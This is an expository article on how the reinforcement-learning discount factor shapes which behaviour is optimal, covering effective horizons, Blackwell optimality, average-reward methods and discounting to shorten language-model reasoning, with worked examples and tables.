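# Choosing the discount factor in reinforcement learning so that agents pursue the goal their trainer intends

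## Rewards, discount factors and the trainer's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. The program is the agent, whatever it acts on is its environment, and the reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The reward may come from a rule written by a programmer, or from a person who watches the agent and presses one key for good moves and another for bad ones. An action can lead to reward long after the agent takes it, so the agent's designer has to decide how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Designers usually do this with a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor, γ (gamma). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ.

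Changing the discount factor γ can change which behaviour is best, even if the rewards stay the same. Programmers often tune γ like any other technical setting, to make learning faster or steadier, but when this changes the best behaviour, they are also changing what they tell the agent to do.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave exponential discounting its modern form in a 1937 article. Fievet argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (2021) that the article was mainly about how to measure utility. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity", called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and rejected any connection between the model and welfare. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue report in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002) that economists still adopted the model almost at once, both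 to describe behaviour and to judge public policy.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot starts on square A of a corridor with five squares, A to E, and its trainer stands on E and wants the robot to come to her. The square the robot occupies is the state, and moving one square left or right is an action (a move left from A leaves the robot on A). A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "always move right". For now, the robot gets a reward of 1 for the move that brings it to E, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move.

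The return is the sum of discounted rewards from a given moment on. With r₀ for the reward of the next action, r₁ for the one after it, and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A robot on A that always moves right collects its reward on the fourth move, so its return is γ³. With γ = 0.9 that comes to 0.729.

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. It is an expected return because, in most tasks, where an action leads depends partly on chance. Researchers write V(s) for the value of state s, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in that state and following the policy afterwards. Under "always move right" with γ = 0.9, V is 0.729 on A, 0.81 on B, 0.9 on C and 1 on D. Each value equals the reward for the next move plus γ times the value of the square where that move ends. This is the Bellman equation, and many learning algorithms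 apply it repeatedly, so the reward at E first raises the estimate for D, then the one for C, and so on back to A.

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the difference between the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy, and the expected return from following the policy throughout. Moving left from B takes the robot to A, where the policy's value is 0.729. Discounting that by one step gives a Q(B, left) of 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656, so the advantage is 0.656 − 0.81, or about −0.154. Moving right is what the policy already does, so its advantage is zero. Because "always move right" is the best policy for these rewards, these are optimal advantages, which compare each action with the best one available and so are never positive.

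If γ = 0, every term of the return except r₀ disappears, and the agent is fully myopic, or short-sighted. On A, B and C both moves are worth nothing, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them and reaches D only by luck. The trainer can fix this by rewarding every move to the right, and then the myopic robot walks straight to her. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone describe the advantages and drawbacks of this approach in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). With γ = 0 the reward function is also the value function, so the agent only has to predict the next reward, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem and far easier than estimating long-run returns. However, the rewards must identify the right move in every situation, so the trainer ends up micromanaging the agent.

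With γ = 1, a reward counts the same however late it arrives. If the only reward is the 1 at the goal, every square is worth 1, and a detour doesn't lower the return. Zhao makes this point with a similar navigation task in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and notes that with any γ below 1, each wasted step does lower the return. A designer who wants both γ = 1 and speed has to penalize delay through the rewards, for example with −1 for every move and 0 for the one that reaches the goal. Knox and Stone find rewards of this kind attractive because they specify the goal and leave the route to the agent, so the agent may find a better route than its trainer knew, or a new one when something blocks the old.

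Most agents use a γ strictly between 0 and 1, which can make them anything from nearly myopic to far-sighted. On B with γ = 0.9, one wasted move left reduces the robot's return by about a fifth, because the robot needs another move to get back to where it was.

The total reward a far-sighted agent can collect also depends on whether the task ends. An episodic task is divided into separate runs. Sutton and Barto, in their teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. Each run stops at an end state, which may represent success (a goal state) or failure. The next run starts afresh, and its rewards don't count towards actions in earlier runs, so an end state has a value of zero. A continuing task never stops, so every later reward counts towards every earlier action, discounted according to γ.

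The corridor becomes a continuing task if the move into E puts the robot back on A and later rewards still count toward the return. The robot then earns 1 on every fourth move, and with γ = 0.9 its return from A rises from 0.729 to about 2.12. With γ = 1 the return is infinite for any policy that keeps reaching the goal, however slowly, so it can no longer be used to distinguish a quick robot from a slow one. Knox and Stone built the continuing version of their own test task this way. They point out that the task could equally be regarded as episodic, with the agent tricked into experiencing it as continuing, so where an episode ends is partly the designer's decision.

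### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. A stricter measure is the half-life, the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight, which equals ln(½)/ln γ.

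| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 10 steps ahead | Weight of a reward 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

People sometimes call 1/(1−γ) a half-life. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) do so in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, but add that it is strictly a "1/e-life", because a reward that many steps away has a weight of about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The true half-life is about 30 per cent shorter.

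Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect an agent's choices. With γ = 0.99, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the hundredth step, and a reward of 10 that is 200 steps away still outweighs a reward of 1 now (10 × 0.134 = 1.34). But according to Hung and colleagues, discounting means that behaviour can adapt only to time scales up to roughly a multiple of the horizon. At a thousand steps, or ten horizons, a reward keeps only about 0.00004 of its weight, so it would have to be enormous to affect behaviour.

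### Steps and seconds

The exponent on γ is the number of steps, and the designer chooses how long a step lasts, so comparing discount factors across systems requires taking step length into account. Knox and Stone mention a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues that learned from a person's rewards with γ = 0.99. Its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps away and was weighted by 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. The effective horizon was half a second. In Knox and Stone's own grid world, where a step took about 800 milliseconds, the same γ gives a horizon of about 80 seconds.

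Changing the step length without adjusting γ therefore changes the agent's objective. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) show that if γ stays fixed while the steps shrink, the horizon in physical time shrinks towards zero. They correct this by treating γ as the discount per unit of time. An agent that acts every δt units then uses γ^δt as its discount factor at each step and collects δt times the reward per unit of time. For example, a controller that makes 10 decisions a second with a per-step factor of 0.99 has a horizon of 10 seconds. If an engineer speeds it up to 50 decisions a second without changing the factor, the horizon falls to 2 seconds. Keeping the horizon at 10 seconds requires raising the factor to about 0.998.

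Designers can also choose γ by first fixing the horizon in physical time. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on steering a rotating detonation engine between modes of operation, sets γ so that 1/(1−γ) equals the chosen time window divided by the time between actions. With a window of 100 time units and an action every 10, γ is 0.9. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) converts the per-step factor into a continuous rate, ρ = −ln γ/Δt, where Δt is the length of a step. For steps of 5 milliseconds and γ = 0.99, the rate is about 2.01 per second, so a reward one second away is again weighted by e^(−2.01), or about 0.134. Samuelson's formula also had a constant rate in the exponent.

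The step length can cause problems even when γ is right. An action that lasts a fiftieth of a second barely alters what follows, so Q(s, a) is very close to V(s) for every action. Tallec and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks to zero in proportion to the step length. An agent that learns Q approximately can then rank its actions wrongly, because its estimation errors can be larger than the differences between them. They propose learning the advantage divided by the step length, which does not vanish. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), De Asis and Sutton observe that physical systems keep changing while the agent decides, so someone has to choose how finely to divide time. They also find a mismatch between the return as algorithms usually define it in steps and the return in continuous time, and suggest a simple modification that brings the two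 closer.

### The learning objective and the task objective

In the corridor, the trainer wants the robot to come to her, but the robot has only the rewards and a rule for adding them up. Knox and Stone call what the trainer wants done the task objective, and it is the standard by which she finally judges the behaviour. The learning objective is the quantity that the agent is built to maximise. The rewards, the discount factor and the presence or absence of an end state together determine it. Knox and Stone call a policy "task optimal" if it does best by the trainer's standard and "MDP optimal" if it maximises the return. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.

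A robot can maximise its learning objective without achieving the trainer's goal. Knox and Stone describe a trainer who teaches a robot to approach her by rewarding every move towards her and no others. Suppose this trainer stands at E in the corridor and gives a reward of 1 for each move right, the episode ends at E, and γ = 0.9. A robot that walks straight from A to E collects four rewards, for a return of about 3.44. A robot that walks to D and then alternates between C and D forever collects a reward on every second move after that, for a return of about 6.16. No policy has a higher return, so these rewards teach the robot to stay near the trainer without ever reaching her. With γ = 0, the same rewards bring the robot straight to E.

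An agent can also behave badly because it is poor at maximising its objective. To distinguish this from a problem with the objective itself, Knox and Stone ran most of their experiments with human trainers in a grid of only 30 squares. In that grid, their planning algorithm recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step and adapted to each change in the rewards within a few steps. When an agent behaved badly there, they could attribute the behaviour to the objective with some confidence.

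The designer and the trainer share responsibility for the outcome. The designer chooses γ, decides whether the agent experiences the task as episodic or continuing, and picks the learning algorithm. The trainer has the task objective in mind and supplies the rewards, but the designer also builds the system that carries those rewards to the agent. In Knox and Stone's experiments, trainers pressed one of two keys, which the program translated into +1 and −1. They knew that faster pressing meant stronger feedback, but not which numbers the keys produced. Because people react with a delay, the program then spread each key press over several recent actions. The agent fitted a model of the trainer's rewards to the results and learned from that model.

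The designer has to find a learning objective that makes the agent do what the trainer wants when the agent maximises it. Knox and Stone conclude that the designer should fit the discount factor to the rewards people actually give. They see some promise in instead teaching trainers to give rewards that suit a chosen γ, because trainers can follow instructions and seem to adapt to the agent they are training. However, they suspect that some appealing algorithms would remain incompatible with human rewards even after instruction and practice.

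## How the discount factor decides which behaviour is best

A trainer who rewards every move to the right gets a robot that walks to her at γ = 0 and one that shuttles between C and D at γ = 0.9. The best behaviour changes at a single value in between. From D, the robot can step onto E, collect 1 and stop, or it can step back to C, collect 1 for returning to D, and then collect another 1 for stepping onto E. The detour gives a discounted return of γ + γ², which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.618. Above that value, each further detour also increases the return, so the best policy is to keep shuttling between C and D and never reach E.

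The designer can find such a threshold by comparing two streams of rewards. Suppose an agent can have 1 now or 3 after ten steps. Waiting is worth 3γ¹⁰, which equals 1 at γ = (1/3)^(1/10), or about 0.896. At γ = 0.9 waiting is worth 1.05, so the agent should wait. Lowering γ to 0.89, a change the designer might consider negligible, reduces that value to 0.94, so the agent should take the 1 instead.

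In that example a higher γ favours the more patient option, but in other cases the preference can reverse twice as γ rises. Suppose stream A gives rewards of 0.4, 0 and 1 on three successive steps, and stream B gives 0, 1.3 and 0. A is worth 0.4 + γ² and B is worth 1.3γ. A's value minus B's is γ² − 1.3γ + 0.4, which factorises into (γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8). A is therefore better when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, and B is better in between.

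| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Better stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | A |
| 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 | B |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.17 | A |

A contains both the earliest reward and the latest one. At low γ, the early 0.4 is enough to beat B. At high γ, the final 1 counts almost in full, so A wins because its total is larger (1.4 against 1.3). Subtracting B from A step by step gives +0.4, −1.3, +1, which changes sign twice. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of thresholds cannot exceed the number of sign changes. If one option has all its advantages early and the other has all of them late, there is at most one threshold. Otherwise there may be several, and a designer who sees the same behaviour at γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 can't assume that it holds in between.

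There is no general limit on how many times the best action can switch as γ changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show this with problems that have a single choice between two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, so its value is a polynomial in γ. They choose the rewards to make this polynomial cross 1, and so make the best action switch, at whatever values of γ they like.

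### Blackwell optimality

For any problem with finitely many states and actions, the reversals stop before γ reaches 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every such problem has at least one policy that is optimal for every γ above some threshold less than 1. Researchers call such a policy Blackwell-optimal. In the three-step example, choosing A is Blackwell-optimal because A is better at every γ above 0.8.

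The proof, as Grand-Clément and Petrik summarise it, starts from the Bellman equation, which for a fixed policy gives one linear condition per state, with γ among the coefficients. Solving these conditions together gives the value of each state as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. (For the robot that shuttles between C and D, the value of D is γ/(1−γ²).) The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. A finite problem has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and one of these is always optimal. There are therefore only finitely many values of γ at which any two of these policies can change order in any state. Above the largest of these values the ranking stays the same, so the policy that is best there remains best all the way up to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher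 (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, credit Smallwood (1966) with the related result that the whole range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it.

The argument depends on the problem being finite. If an agent could wait any number of steps n before collecting a reward of n/(n+1), the best waiting time would grow without limit as γ approached 1, so no single policy would be optimal for every γ near 1.

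Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. It can be higher than the value from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, and they report that earlier papers often overlooked the difference. Their example has three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately, the second gives 0, 6 and −8 on successive steps, and the third gives 0, 8/3 and −16/9. The first action is best below γ = 1/4, is worse than the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and is optimal from 1/2 upwards. At exactly γ = 3/4, however, the third action has the same value as the first, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4. A designer who solves the problem at 3/4 might therefore get the third action, which is worse than the first at every higher γ.

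Anyone who knew this number, or any upper bound on it, could find Blackwell-optimal policies with ordinary algorithms for discounted problems. Methods that find these policies directly use power series or long chains of nested linear programs, and Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no available implementation of either.

### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

The number of states alone gives no bound on the threshold. An agent that chooses between 1 now and 1.001 on the next step switches at about 0.999, and shrinking the difference between the rewards pushes the threshold as close to 1 as one likes. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore assume that all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m. The threshold is then a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and a theorem from number theory limits how close together two different roots can be. They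 conclude that the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N), N = 2S − 1, L = 2S · r · m^(2S) · 4^S,

S is the number of states and r is the largest numerator among the rewards, ignoring signs.

For the five-square corridor with a reward of 1 for every move right, η is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴³. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − η to 1. The true threshold in that corridor is 0.618, so the bound is correct but too close to 1 to be useful to a designer.

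Later work has tightened this bound a great deal. In *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) study two-player games, which include the single-agent problem as a special case. They show that if chance plays no part and the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, the threshold is at most 1 − 1/(24W · C(2n, n)), where n is the number of states and C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. This lowers the corridor's bound to about 0.9998, an effective horizon of about 6,000 steps, but for 20 states the same formula allows a horizon of 3.3 trillion steps. They also derive bounds that approach 1 more slowly in large problems with small rewards, but they say that even these are too close to 1 to give fast algorithms.

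Better proofs can't remove the difficulty altogether, because some problems have extreme thresholds. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves the bounds again, but it also cites problems with random transitions in which the required horizon grows roughly as 2^(n/3). Even when transitions are deterministic, the horizon can grow faster than any fixed power of n. These are worst cases, and an ordinary task may have a threshold as mild as the corridor's, but a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell whether hers does.

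A γ above the threshold also does not guarantee that the agent does what the trainer wants. In the corridor, where every move right earns a reward, the Blackwell-optimal policy never reaches the trainer. Blackwell optimality determines which policy is best for a far-sighted agent under the given rewards, but those rewards may be wrong for the task.

### Average reward

For continuing tasks, designers can drop the discount factor and maximise the long-run average reward per step. In the continuing version of the corridor, where the robot earns 1 for reaching E and then starts again from A, a robot that walks straight earns 1 every four moves, an average of 0.25. A robot that wastes two moves on each trip averages about 0.17. Designers can therefore tell the two robots apart by their average reward, which they could not do by their undiscounted returns.

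Discounted value and average reward are closely related. Dewanto and Gallagher give the expansion

V(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Here g is the policy's average reward per step, which the formula assumes is the same from every starting state. The bias h(s) is how much more or less total reward the agent collects starting from state s than it would by receiving g at every step. As γ approaches 1, any difference between policies in g/(1−γ) grows without limit and outweighs their difference in bias, so a Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest average reward.

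The reverse does not hold, because anything that happens only for a limited time has no effect on the average reward. *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an example in which every policy with some chance of stepping the right way ends up in the same state and has an average reward of 1, however long it takes to get there. A policy that arrives sooner has a higher discounted return. In 1969, Veinott published a remedy, which is to compare policies by average reward first, then break ties by bias, then by further terms of the expansion. In a finite problem, finitely many terms are enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy.

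A much lower γ may be enough if a designer only needs the highest average reward. For deterministic problems with n states and rewards no larger than W, Allamigeon and colleagues cite a bound of 8Wn³ on the required horizon. With 20 states and rewards no larger than 1, that is 64,000 steps, compared with 3.3 trillion under Gaubert and colleagues' formula for Blackwell optimality.

### Why the discount factor can drop out

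Average reward and discounting are linked by an identity that holds at every γ below 1, and on which Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, build much of their case. Take a policy and let d(s) be the fraction of time that it spends in state s in the long run. Average the discounted values over the states with these fractions as weights, and call the result V̄. Now take the same weighted average of both sides of the Bellman equation. The immediate rewards average to g. The values of the next states average to V̄ again, because an agent whose current state follows the long-run fractions has a next state that follows them too. So

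V̄ = g + γV̄, and therefore V̄ = g/(1−γ).

In the continuing corridor with γ = 0.9, the values of A, B, C and D under "always move right" are about 2.12, 2.36, 2.62 and 2.91. The robot spends a quarter of its time on each square, so the average value is 2.5. This matches the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, which is 0.25/0.1.

Because the factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, ranking policies by V̄ gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues add that the same reasoning covers any scheme that discounts rewards only by their delay, as long as the weights add up to a finite total. The reasoning fails for hyperbolic discounting, whose weights add up to infinity.

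γ can still affect which behaviour counts as best in a continuing task, because common algorithms such as Q-learning don't maximise V̄. They pick, in each state, the action with the highest discounted value from that state. Naik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that has only one real choice, where going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose that each route takes five steps and leads back to the start, and that the reward of 2 comes on the fifth step. Going right then averages 0.4 per step and going left averages 0.2. But an agent at the start goes right only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which means γ must be above about 0.84.

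At γ = 0.5, the average value V̄ is 0.8 for going right and 0.4 for going left, as the identity requires. Going right has the higher average because V̄ includes the states just before the reward, where the value is high. But the agent chooses at the start, where the value of going right is only 0.13 and the value of going left is 1.03.

### Whether discounted learning is an optimisation problem

Naik and colleagues go further and claim that discounted learning in continuing tasks is not an optimisation problem at all and is incompatible with function approximation. An agent uses function approximation when it computes its actions or values from a formula with adjustable numbers, such as a neural network, instead of storing a separate entry for every state. Any agent in a large environment has to do this.

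1. An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a single number.
2. The usual definition of an optimal policy under discounting has no such function. It requires the policy's value to be at least as high as every other policy's in every state.
3. This condition leaves many pairs of policies unranked, because one may be better in some states and worse in others.
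4. For an agent that can store a separate action for each state this does no harm, because Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is best in every state at once.
5. An agent that uses function approximation usually can't represent that policy, and there is generally no policy within its reach that beats all the others in every state.
6. The "best representable policy" is therefore undefined.

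Suppose an agent alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever it does. The action "left" earns a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and "right" earns 0 in X and 1.2 in Y. The best policy is to go left in X and right in Y. But if the agent can't tell the states apart and has to use the same action in both, then at γ = 0.5 neither action is better from both states. Always going left has a discounted return of 1.33 from X and 0.67 from Y, while always going right has a return of 0.80 from X and 1.60 from Y.

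The designer can supply the missing number by averaging the values over states, but must then choose the weights. Naik and colleagues consider the options and conclude that researchers should maximise average reward directly. Weighting each state by the fraction of time the agent spends there in the long run gives average reward, by the identity above, so γ no longer affects the objective. Letting γ approach 1 also gives average reward, whatever the weights. They argue that weights based on where the agent starts would give too much importance to the early part of a task that never ends, and the agent may never see its start states again. Any other fixed weights are extra information that the agent has to be given, and using them amounts to judging it on a different problem.

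Start-state weights may not suit the task, but they do give every policy a single number, and maximising that number is a standard problem when the policy formula is continuous or the set of policies is finite. *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) writes the objective as the policy's discounted value averaged over a fixed distribution of start states. In the example, if the agent always starts in X, the best choice changes from left to right as γ rises past 5/6. So a fixed start distribution restores the objective, but also makes γ part of it again.

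The same paper warns of a drawback: a policy that is optimal for one start distribution may not be optimal for another. In the example, an agent that starts in Y should go right at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The agent must also be able to return to its start states during learning. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), which adopts this objective, says that such resets are "absolutely necessary" unless one makes strong assumptions about the environment's behaviour. It defends the objective as the more natural choice when the aim is to produce one good policy at the end of training.

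The title of Naik and colleagues' paper overstates their result, but their argument shows that, with function approximation, discounting gives a well-defined objective only if there is a distribution over start states. Whether the objective should depend on where the agent starts varies with the task. A trainer who will judge a robot on trips from a known position already has a start distribution, while one who wants a data centre kept cool for years has little reason to care about the first hour.

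An agent with a sound objective can still learn the wrong behaviour if its learning rule doesn't follow that objective. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise the return. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) analyses an update for discounted problems that leaves out how changing the policy affects which states the agent visits. In its example, the agent has to behave the same way in every state. One action gives a reward of 1 at the start and eventually leads to a reward of 100, while the other has no advantage in the short or long run. Yet the expected updates push the agent towards always choosing the second action, which is the worst policy whether or not rewards are discounted.

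### Learning from average reward

Optimising average reward removes the need to choose γ but makes learning harder. Schwartz published the basic algorithm, R-learning, in 1993. It estimates the average reward, subtracts that estimate from each reward, and learns from the difference. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) extends the approach to tasks whose actions take different lengths of time, and explains that this subtraction keeps the value estimates from growing without bound.

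With γ below 1, each application of the Bellman equation multiplies the largest error in the estimates by at most γ, so the estimates converge to a single solution. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that the average-reward version has no such guarantee and no unique solution. Adding the same constant to every state's value gives another solution. According to the same paper, the first convergence proof for a standard average-reward method avoided this ambiguity by making an assumption that fails even when the agent stores a separate value for every state.

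Average-reward methods also tend to need an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, since otherwise an early mistake could permanently fix its average. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, where they turned requirements written in formal logic into rewards. They use requirements that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, which suits tasks that never end. To check such a requirement, the agent tracks its progress in a small automaton, but combining the automaton with the environment can create states from which the agent cannot return. Kazemi and colleagues design the combination so that the agent can always return. In their experiments on continuing tasks, the average-reward method reliably found optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods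 failed. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts average reward for agents that learn the whole probability distribution of an outcome, not only its mean.

A compromise is to keep discounting but subtract the average reward from each reward. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that this substantially improves discounted methods on continuing tasks, and that the improvement grows as γ approaches 1. The expansion of V(s) explains why. If the average reward is 1, every value contains a constant of 100 at γ = 0.99 and of 1,000 at γ = 0.999, while the differences between states that should guide the agent may be only a few units. Subtracting the average reward removes this constant. In a task that never ends, this lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking. In a task that can end, it would make ending more or less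 attractive.

Even with centring, the choice of γ can hurt performance. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centring improved or maintained performance for every algorithm and every group of tasks in the study, but that a large γ could still make performance notably worse in many cases. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) notes that a centred version of a popular algorithm still performs worse in some tasks when γ is large. These losses come from the difficulty of learning, so they don't show that the far-sighted objective was wrong.

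### Discounting to shorten a language model's reasoning

A language model that answers questions has an obvious start distribution, because each answer begins from a new question. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses discounting in this setting to get shorter answers. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token (a word or part of a word) takes time and computing power. During training, a program called a verifier gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a correct answer earns 1 whatever its length, so the reward gives the model no incentive to be brief.

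If each token counts as a step, a correct answer after K tokens of reasoning is worth γ^K, and a shorter correct answer is worth more. A wrong answer is worth 0 at any length, so stopping early pays only if the answer still has a good chance of being right. Let p be the model's probability of success, L the average number of steps in its successful answers, and H the maximum length. Ayoub and colleagues show that the expected discounted reward is

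p · (1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)) + a remainder of at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)² in size.

When γ is close enough to 1, any difference in accuracy p outweighs the term containing the length L, so length matters only between equally accurate policies. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers on average. If the model can choose from only finitely many policies, each question has a threshold for γ, by the argument given earlier. For a finite set of questions, the highest of these thresholds works for all of them.

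A discount factor below the threshold can reduce accuracy. Suppose a model can reason for 500 tokens and be right 90 per cent of the time, or for 300 tokens and be right 85 per cent of the time. The longer method has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.9997. At γ = 0.999, the discounted reward is 0.55 for the longer method and 0.63 for the shorter one, so training would favour the less accurate method. A discount factor that barely reduces the reward in a task of ten steps can reduce it greatly in one of several hundred.

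The theoretical bound on the threshold isn't useful here, because it depends on the number of states and every possible sequence of tokens is a state. Ayoub and colleagues instead recommend searching for the lowest γ that keeps training accuracy at the level reached without discounting.

The training recipe leaves the reward for correct formatting undiscounted and counts only tokens inside the marked reasoning section towards K. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by about 0.5 to 1 per cent, because the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. Discounting can also push a model to stop early and forget how to reason, so the recipe penalises the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. Shorter answers also provide less training data, so the recipe adjusts the number of answers per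 question where necessary to keep the totals comparable.

They trained four models with and without discounting. They trained and tested two of them on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (harder competition problems). They trained the other two on a separate collection of problems and tested them on four harder tests. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, and length is the mean number of tokens in a response.

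| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Length, undiscounted | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
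| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter. On GSM8K and MATH, where the averages cover three training runs with ten evaluation runs each, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. The larger gains on AMC 2023 are harder to interpret because they come from five evaluation runs per model on a small contest set. Both larger models lost a little accuracy on OLYMPIAD.

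Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of γ for each model and dataset, kept those that matched or beat the undiscounted model's training accuracy, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The experiments therefore show that a suitable γ existed in these cases and that the accuracy it preserved in training mostly carried over to the tests, but they don't show that a designer could pick such a value in advance. When the team varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

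## Reasons for valuing sooner rewards more

Ayoub and colleagues discounted rewards because they wanted shorter answers, so their discount factor expressed part of their goal. Designers also discount because a task may end early, because people are impatient, because some theories of rational choice call for it, or because it keeps returns finite. These reasons justify a particular γ only if they match something the trainer wants or something true of the agent's environment.

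### The cost of time

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to reach her as fast as possible. One route always takes 10 steps. The other takes 2 steps if a door is open and 20 if it is shut. The door is equally likely to be open or shut, so this route takes 11 steps on average. If the robot receives a reward of 1 after its last step, a trip of n steps is worth γⁿ.

| Learning objective | Sure route | Gamble | Better route |
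|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.466 | Gamble |
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.899 | Sure route |
| −1 per step, γ = 1 | −10 | −11 | Sure route |
| −1 per step, γ = 0.9 | −6.51 | −5.34 | Gamble |

The value γⁿ of a reward of 1 received after n steps falls quickly over the first few steps and more slowly later. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps and another is equally likely to take 2 or 20. At γ = 0.9, arriving after 2 steps instead of 10 adds 0.46 to the return, while arriving after 20 subtracts only 0.23. The risky route is therefore worth as much as a sure trip of about 7.3 steps. At γ = 0.99, the curve is almost straight over this range, so the average time matters more, and the sure route is better because it averages 10 steps rather than 11. The sure route becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.975.

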